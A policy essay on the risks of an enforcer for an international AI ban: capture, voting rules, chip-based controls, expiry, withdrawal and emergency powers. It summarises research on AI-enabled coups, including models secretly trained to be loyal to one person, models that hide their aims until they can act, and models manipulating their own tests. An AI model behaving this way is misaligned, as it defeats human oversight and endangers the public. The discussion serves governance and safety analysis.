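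An AI treaty would offer similar opportunities. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers in other member countries. China could tell the inspectors that a Uyghur computer scientist who has fled to Norway is working on forbidden training methods, and ask to interview her. Even if the interview cleared her, Chinese officials would have learned where she works and whom she knows. Outsiders would struggle to tell that the accusation was false, because the inspectors would have to keep the details of forbidden methods secret.

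Powerful democracies might also be tempted to misuse enforcement powers. In January 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover among the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, which partly confirmed Saddam Hussein's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies.

### Taking over the enforcer

Interpol's forerunner, the International Criminal Police Commission, had its headquarters in Vienna, and its members had agreed that the city's police chief would be its president. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Nazis removed the police chief and replaced him as president with a member of the SS. In 1940 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Nazi security police and later one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, became president, and the headquarters moved to Berlin. Historians disagree about how much the Nazis used the commission's files.

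Whoever controlled Vienna controlled the presidency, so Germany did not have to win over the other members. The founders of an AI authority would face the same problem when choosing a site for its headquarters. Even if they chose a small neutral country, a stronger neighbour could occupy it.

A government can also pressure an official it cannot replace. In 2018 Meng Hongwei, Interpol's president and a Chinese vice-minister, disappeared on a trip home. China announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation. A Chinese court later imprisoned him for bribery. He may have been guilty, but other Chinese officials working abroad could see that an international post would not protect them.

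These episodes did a good deal of harm to individuals, but they did not turn Interpol or the UN committee into a tyrant. Neither had police or soldiers of its own, so both depended on national governments to act. An AI enforcer with armed inspectors, or with the only advanced AI in the world, would be far more useful to whoever took control of it.

### Why tyrannies have ended

Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control almost every part of life, could have lasted much longer. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Economic failure did not bring their systems down either. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

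Succession was the weak point of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not control. All three had risen through the party, but they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to the old system. Caplan thinks this was mainly because they could compare their countries with others. Party leaders were best placed to preserve the system, but they were also the most likely to lose faith in it because they saw more of the outside world than ordinary citizens did.

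A regime can shut out foreign influence, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Rival states therefore limit tyranny both by disillusioning a regime's future leaders and by making isolation dangerous.

Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. Caplan thinks the three warring superstates of George Orwell's *1984* would also be more stable than real totalitarian regimes were, because each had to keep up only with two others as backward as itself. So having several powers is not enough of a safeguard if all of them are tyrannies.

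Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He also considered cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, which a regime could use to keep doubters out of power. With such screening, he put the risk at 3 percent if parents decide how to use it and 10 percent if governments regulate it extensively.

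Caplan admits that these numbers are guesses, and they do not settle how dangerous an AI authority would be. He counts countries because independent ones can offer an alternative. An AI authority would leave the number of countries at about 193, which taken literally points to his lowest figure. But if no country could resist the authority or leave it, countries would be independent only in name, and the risk would be closer to his highest figure.

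In a footnote, Caplan answers two objections from Nick Bostrom, who edited the book. The first is that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replies that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worries that it might not stay one, and that no free country would then be left outside it.

The second objection is that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest, so a world tyranny would not need to begin democratically. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. Much of the current argument about ASI depends on whether he was right. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, which supports him so far, but an AI that could rapidly improve itself might widen the gap. Keeping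 the world divided among many countries would then offer little protection.

### Rulers who need nobody's help

Stalin's system changed after his death because other people had to run it. Dictators still need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do all this work, so a ruler would no longer need these people.

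Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. These systems could outdo the best human experts at skills such as hacking, planning and designing weapons, and could control robots that replace soldiers. There could also be a great many of them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

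In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Its suppliers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

In another scenario, the head of an AI company has replaced his researchers with AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation does the same to the next, until an army buys a model that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover.

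A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps claiming that security required it. They might not need to control the whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

After the coup, the new ruler could replace even his own supporters with AI systems. He might also solve the problem of succession by having AI systems pursue his goals long after his death. Caplan imagined a regime using brain scans to find secret doubters in the party. A regime run by AI would have few human officials who could secretly doubt it or return from a foreign trip wanting reforms.

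Davidson and colleagues agree with Caplan that it helps to have states outside a tyrant's control. If plotters control only one state, other states may be able to stop them from making their rule permanent. But a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give the plotters power over everyone else.

The danger from the enforcer of an AI ban depends on what AI it has. If the ban works and covers the enforcer too, a plotter has no superhuman systems to use. An inspectorate that builds no AI must then rely on human inspectors, who can refuse orders. A dominant state that exempts itself would be much more dangerous, and so would a monopoly like MAGIC, because the law would guarantee a small group exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and supporters of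 MAGIC would answer that governments do need one for that purpose.

Some dangers would remain under a ban because people could keep using existing models. A police state could already use them to read its citizens' messages. If the inspectorate adopted Scher's idea of having AI systems review developers' code, whoever trained those systems might secretly make them ignore one country's violations.

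### One enforcer or three

Caplan's argument suggests dividing enforcement among several bodies. If a single world enforcer has a 1 percent chance of being captured each year, its chance of being captured within 50 years is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

If three enforcers each run an independent 1 percent risk per year of becoming tyrants, the chance that all three do so within 50 years is about 6 percent (0.39 cubed), but the chance that at least one does is 78 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰).

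The relevant figure depends on what a captured enforcer can do alone. If the other two can restrain it, a would-be tyrant must capture all three, and dividing the power cuts the risk from 39 to 6 percent. If the three decide by majority vote, capturing two is enough, and the risk is 34 percent, only slightly lower than with a single enforcer. If any one of them can bomb a data centre or license a secret ASI project, the risk is 78 percent, so a single enforcer would be safer.

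The three enforcers would probably not be independent of one another. A war or a terrorist attack could lead several governments to grant emergency powers at the same time. All three might buy AI from the same company, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a few compromised systems could corrupt an entire AI workforce. The first enforcer to be taken over could also help to bribe, hack or threaten the others.

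The table shows what happens if half or all of each enforcer's yearly risk comes from events that would capture all three at once.

| Chance of capture within 50 years | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks independent | 78% | 34% | 6% |
| Half the risk shared | 63% | 32% | 23% |
| All the risk shared | 39% | 39% | 39% |

Sharing half the risk makes the worst outcome almost four times as likely. If all the risk is shared, three enforcers are no safer than one. The fall of the first enforcer would warn the other two, which may lower their risk, but only if they still have time and power to respond.

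The calculation also assumes that a captured enforcer stays captured. If each enforcer had a 20 percent chance a year of getting free, and the risks were independent, the chance of all three ever being captured at the same time would be well under 1 percent. Being able to remove a bad enforcer may therefore matter as much as having a second and third one, and lock-in is dangerous because it prevents that removal.

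Nobody knows the true yearly risk. Interpol and its forerunner have come under a tyrant's control once in 103 years, which is close to the 1 percent used here, but one case is far too little evidence to confirm that figure.

### Tyranny without a ban

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They argue that having no ban would be worse, because they expect that a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would then build ASI with little public oversight. If its builders could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. A ban would leave time to create institutions that could prevent this. They add that many of the powers they want have precedents, since the United States already spies on some of its own people, inspects nuclear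 plants and restricts what scientists may publish about nuclear research.

The figure of one to ten people is a forecast. For now, the head of an AI company still needs engineers to work for him and a government to tolerate him. In June 2026 the US government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within a day, so a company might not keep sole control of an ASI for long. But that would be little comfort if control passed to a handful of officials instead. If Davidson and colleagues are right, the number of people whose cooperation matters will shrink as AI replaces staff.

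The argument also depends on somebody being able to control ASI, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely. If the chance is 10 percent, the risk of that kind of tyranny is at most 10 percent, even if every controlled ASI led to it, while the risk of losing control could be as high as 90 percent. For someone who accepts those numbers, the risk of losing control is a much stronger reason to want a ban than the fear of tyranny. The argument about ten people should be most persuasive to people who expect ASI to be easy to control, and they are the least likely to want a ban for other reasons.

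A captured inspectorate would not necessarily become a world tyranny. If one capture in ten led to tyranny, a single enforcer's 39 percent risk of capture would mean about a 4 percent risk of tyranny over 50 years. If the enforcer had its own ASI and half of captures led to tyranny, the risk would be about 20 percent. With these invented figures, the risk of tyranny is lower than the 10 percent above if inspectors enforce the ban, but higher if an ASI monopoly does.

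Some critics reject the choice between a powerful enforcer and ten people with an ASI. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the world does not need a world government to solve its problems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would keep it in many hands. Caplan thinks history supports a moderate approach. He writes that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged total war on it often starved. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he expects people to exaggerate such dangers. Davidson and colleagues think rules for companies and governments could make the risk of an AI coup very low if work on them started at once, and they do not call for a halt.

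This middle course could work as long as several companies and countries have similarly capable AI, because none of them could dictate to the others. Davidson and colleagues themselves doubt that this will last. They expect that once AI can do AI research better than people, the leading project will progress much faster and perhaps gain a huge advantage. Having many projects also doesn't stop one of them from losing control of its system. And somebody would still have to enforce the rules against coups, including on the governments that wrote them.

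Another problem with Scher and colleagues' comparison is that it treats the ban as temporary. They want it to last until ASI is safe, which they think could take decades. But Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He warns that someone might work to keep an AI agreement in place even after safe development had become possible. Companies that owned the permitted models and officials whose jobs depended on the ban would have a reason to do so. If the risk of someone capturing a single enforcer were 1 percent a year, extending the ban from 50 years to 100 would raise the total risk from 39 to 63 percent.

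## Rules that limit the enforcer, and what they cost

The longer an enforcer exists, the more chances there are to capture it, so an expiry date would limit that risk. The founders could also narrow the enforcer's mandate, separate its inspectors from its judges, let courts review its decisions, deny it soldiers, share control of the chips and allow members to leave. Each of these rules makes abuse harder but can also delay or prevent action against a real violation.

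### Limiting the enforcer's powers

A narrow mandate guards against the kind of expansion that turned sanctions on the Taliban into a worldwide blacklist. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) want any agreement enforced through AI chips to address only genuine threats to international security. They suggest that governments write this limit into their laws or constitutions. They would also put the controls only on specialised AI chips, not on people's phones.

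A government can call almost any opponent a security threat. A list of what the enforcer may inspect, such as clusters of more than 16 H100s, leaves less room for argument, but developers may find a dangerous method that isn't on the list. If a laboratory made an old model far more capable by having thousands of copies work together, inspectors whose mandate covered only training could do nothing until the members amended the mandate.

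If inspectors and judges are separate, a government that corrupts the inspectors must still convince the judges. But the judges need time to study the evidence, and inspectors may be unable to explain a tip without exposing a spy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any country. This would make it harder for a hostile government to harass a rival's companies, but inspectors would need three years to visit 60 suspicious sites there.

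Court review protects people from secret accusations, but it can be slow. Yassin Kadi needed almost twelve years to clear his name. A court can save time by letting officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected spy but must apply to a special court within seven days. An enforcer of AI restrictions could freeze a suspicious computing cluster for a week, then have to persuade a judge that the freeze was justified. If it was a mistake, the owner would lose a week's work. A judge should approve a bombing beforehand, because it can't be undone.

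The American court is also a warning, because it meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. It turned down just 11 of almost 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012. It sends some requests back for changes, so this figure doesn't prove that the judges approve whatever they receive, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do.

An enforcer with no soldiers of its own cannot stage a coup, because it must ask its members for troops or hackers and they can refuse to take part in an abuse. But they can also refuse when the cause is good. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council authorised a force of 5,500 peacekeepers. More than two months later only about 550 were there, and the killers had murdered some 800,000 people. An enforcer of AI restrictions might have even less time. Members could assign units in advance, but a government could still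 call its unit home.

### How many votes to require

Suppose a council of five votes on whether to act on accusations. Each member independently votes for action with probability 0.8 if the violation is real and 0.2 if the accusation is a pretext.

If action requires all five votes, the council acts on a real violation 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵) and on a pretext 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). If three votes are enough, it acts on 94 percent of real violations and 6 percent of pretexts. The last column of the table assumes that the violator is one of the five members and always votes no.

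| Votes needed | Acts on a real violation | Acts on a pretext | Acts on a real violation by a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 99% | 26% | 97% |
| Three | 94% | 6% | 82% |
| Four | 74% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Five | 33% | 0.03% | 0% |

Unanimity gives the violator a veto, so the council never acts against it. The Executive Council's consensus rule has the same effect in the Nevada case. If the violator were barred from voting but the other four still had to agree, the council would act only 41 percent of the time. Under majority rule, the violator needs allies to block action. One ally that always votes no lowers the chance of action from 82 to 51 percent, and two reduce it to zero.

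Raising the requirement from three votes to four prevents about five wrongful actions for every 100 false accusations, but it lets about 20 more violators escape for every 100 true ones. If true and false accusations are equally common, the stricter rule is better only if a wrongful action does more than four times as much harm as a missed violation. That might be true of a missile strike on a nuclear power but is unlikely to be true of an inspection. A council could therefore require two votes to send inspectors, three to freeze chips and four to use force.

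These figures assume that each member judges independently. If all five relied on the same American intelligence report, they would tend to be right or wrong together. If they always reached the same judgment, every rule in the table would lead to action on 80 percent of real violations and 20 percent of pretexts, unless the violator had a veto.

### Sharing control of the chips

A vote to close a data centre achieves little if its owner ignores the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) and its companion papers propose building enforcement into the chips. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. If someone broke in, the enclosure could permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options* justifies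 this design on the grounds that rival states may not trust any organisation enough to let it inspect their AI programmes closely.

Chips could also need a regularly renewed licence to keep running. If five states all had to sign it, any one of them could shut down a data centre by refusing. With the probabilities above, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one would do so on a pretext. Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite rule, where a signature from any one of several major states is enough. A small country could then keep its computers running during a quarrel with the United States if China signed for it. But an accused great power could sign its own licence, which would restore its veto over enforcement. Requiring three signatures out of five would build the majority rule into the hardware.

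Chips could also guarantee everyone some computing power. Small clusters would run anything, and certain approved models would run everywhere, so no government could switch off a hospital's diagnostic system. But members could not withdraw a model's approval, even if someone later found a way to make the model dangerous.

Changing the rules on the chips raises a similar problem. If all or most members must sign each change, no single state can rewrite the rules for its own benefit. But if one government secretly found a flaw that let its own chips evade the rules, it might be able to block the fix by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make the arrangement unacceptable to important states.

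Governments would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one made by each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. In their example, this might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent. Inspectors could examine one finished device in a thousand. A government that planted 1,000 compromised devices would then have a 63 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), although it might need only one to steal a model.

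### Brakes that need no trust

A simpler agreement would have the chips report how people use them but not limit that use. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying immediately. Under automatic limits, the honest side would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips, which would give the cheater more time to build a lead.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show why that lead matters. Suppose each of two rivals values the present balance of power at 1, winning a race at 1.5, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. Racing brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If whoever cheats first otherwise wins 75 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so both should comply. If the lead raises the chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.12 and the agreement fails. (The values for losing and catastrophe are illustrative.)

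Reporting would not be enough if a cheater could win within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie do not find such a quick win plausible at present.

Rivals could also agree beforehand on when to slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a list of warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their own tests, or unusual jumps in computing. Both countries would slow or pause specified work when these signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly wants the two governments to define what kind of threat would make them slow down. It was responding in part to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

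A shared trigger partly answers Bessent, because neither country would have to stop first. An enforcer would also find it harder to invent a new reason for each intervention. But somebody must measure the warning signs, and a company that has to stop when AI does half of its research has a reason to understate that share. A danger that nobody had listed would not trigger a stop.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force has no police and no founding treaty. Its members assess one another's controls and publish two lists of countries that fall short, and banks then become warier of those countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on the milder "grey list" cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Chip makers and cloud companies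 could respond similarly to a list of countries that refused AI inspections. Powerful countries might still escape listing, since the task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's requests.

### When the restrictions should end

A restriction that lasts longer than the danger leaves the enforcer with powers it no longer needs. In his July 2026 paper, Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap on training. He asks whether each condition tracks the danger, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it.

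A fixed expiry date is the easiest condition to check, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers could also prepare for it and might start huge training runs the day after the cap expires. The cap could instead end after a long period without serious AI accidents. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and the good behaviour of permitted models would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

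Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track the danger best. But it is hard to know how much progress is enough to lift the cap. In one experiment he cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that had lifted the cap after the first result would have made a mistake.

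Finke recommends an initial term of five years because nobody has agreed on the right conditions for relaxing the cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions, and the members would have to approve them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the restrictions for two years or let them end.

This arrangement protects members against a permanent enforcer, but a government that wants to race could refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide if unanimity seems too unlikely. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date, so the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after everyone else thought them unnecessary.

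The default matters a lot in the voting example, because a ban that expires unless renewed can lapse while it is still needed. Suppose each of five members independently votes to renew the ban with probability 0.8. A majority will renew it 94 percent of the time. But a ban with five-year terms needs nine renewals to last 50 years, and it has only a 58 percent chance of getting all nine. If renewal had to be unanimous, the ban would probably fail at the first vote.

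Limits on nuclear weapons have already lapsed this way. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### The right to leave

If members can leave the treaty, they do not have to obey a captured enforcer forever, and the threat of departures gives the enforcer a reason not to abuse its power. But a member can also leave in order to lawfully build what the treaty forbids, so the right to leave can shorten breakout time.

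Finke proposes letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they can protect themselves from outsiders. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could compete, he would not include a right to withdraw.

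A member with 100,000 H100s that gives four months' notice could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations 23 days after leaving. Scher and colleagues' rule that a departing member must first give up its large clusters would prevent this, but a country escaping an abusive enforcer would then have to leave without the chips that make leaving worthwhile.

Scher and colleagues mention the possible compromise of keeping important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew. The owner would then depend on its host's good faith, even while obeying the rules.

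An AI treaty should require a country that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again if it later decides to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. An AI treaty could also borrow a rule from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. That would stop a government from leaving to build a weapon for a war it was already fighting, but it would also keep a country in the treaty when its attacker had taken control of the enforcer.

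### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A breakout could take only weeks, so an enforcer would probably need some power to act before its members finished deliberating. Governments often keep emergency powers long after the emergency has ended.

The US Congress tried to prevent this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner. But presidents keep renewing emergencies, and since the 1980s they have been able to veto Congress's attempts to end them. Both houses voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48.

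The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Iranians were holding American diplomats hostage. Iran freed them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little 2025). By 2019 its main purpose was to give a legal basis for settling who owned the former shah's assets, according to a congressional report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

Most emergencies end. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 that presidents declared from November 1979 to 14 September 2001. Of these, 23 have ended, nine remain in force and the status of one is unclear. But presidents replaced some of the 23 with new emergencies on the same subject. One of the nine still in force concerns export controls, which the US government now uses to restrict AI chips. President George W. Bush declared it in August 2001 because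 the law that authorized the controls had lapsed. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency.

Many of these declarations only support sanctions, so a long emergency is not necessarily a tyranny. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) offers better evidence of danger. It studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4 percent, for example, it would rise to 7 percent. An earlier version put the increase at 59 percent and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The declaration may not cause all the damage, because a country already in trouble is more likely to declare an emergency.

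Emergency powers are safer when someone other than the person using them can end them. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end it, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 percent.

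An AI enforcer could follow a similar rule. Its director could freeze a suspect's chips for 21 days. Three of the council's five members could then extend the freeze for three months, and any further extension would need four votes. With the probabilities used above, a freeze based on a pretext would pass both votes only 0.04 percent of the time. A justified freeze would pass both 69 percent of the time, so the enforcer would have to unfreeze the chips of about three in ten real violators within four months.
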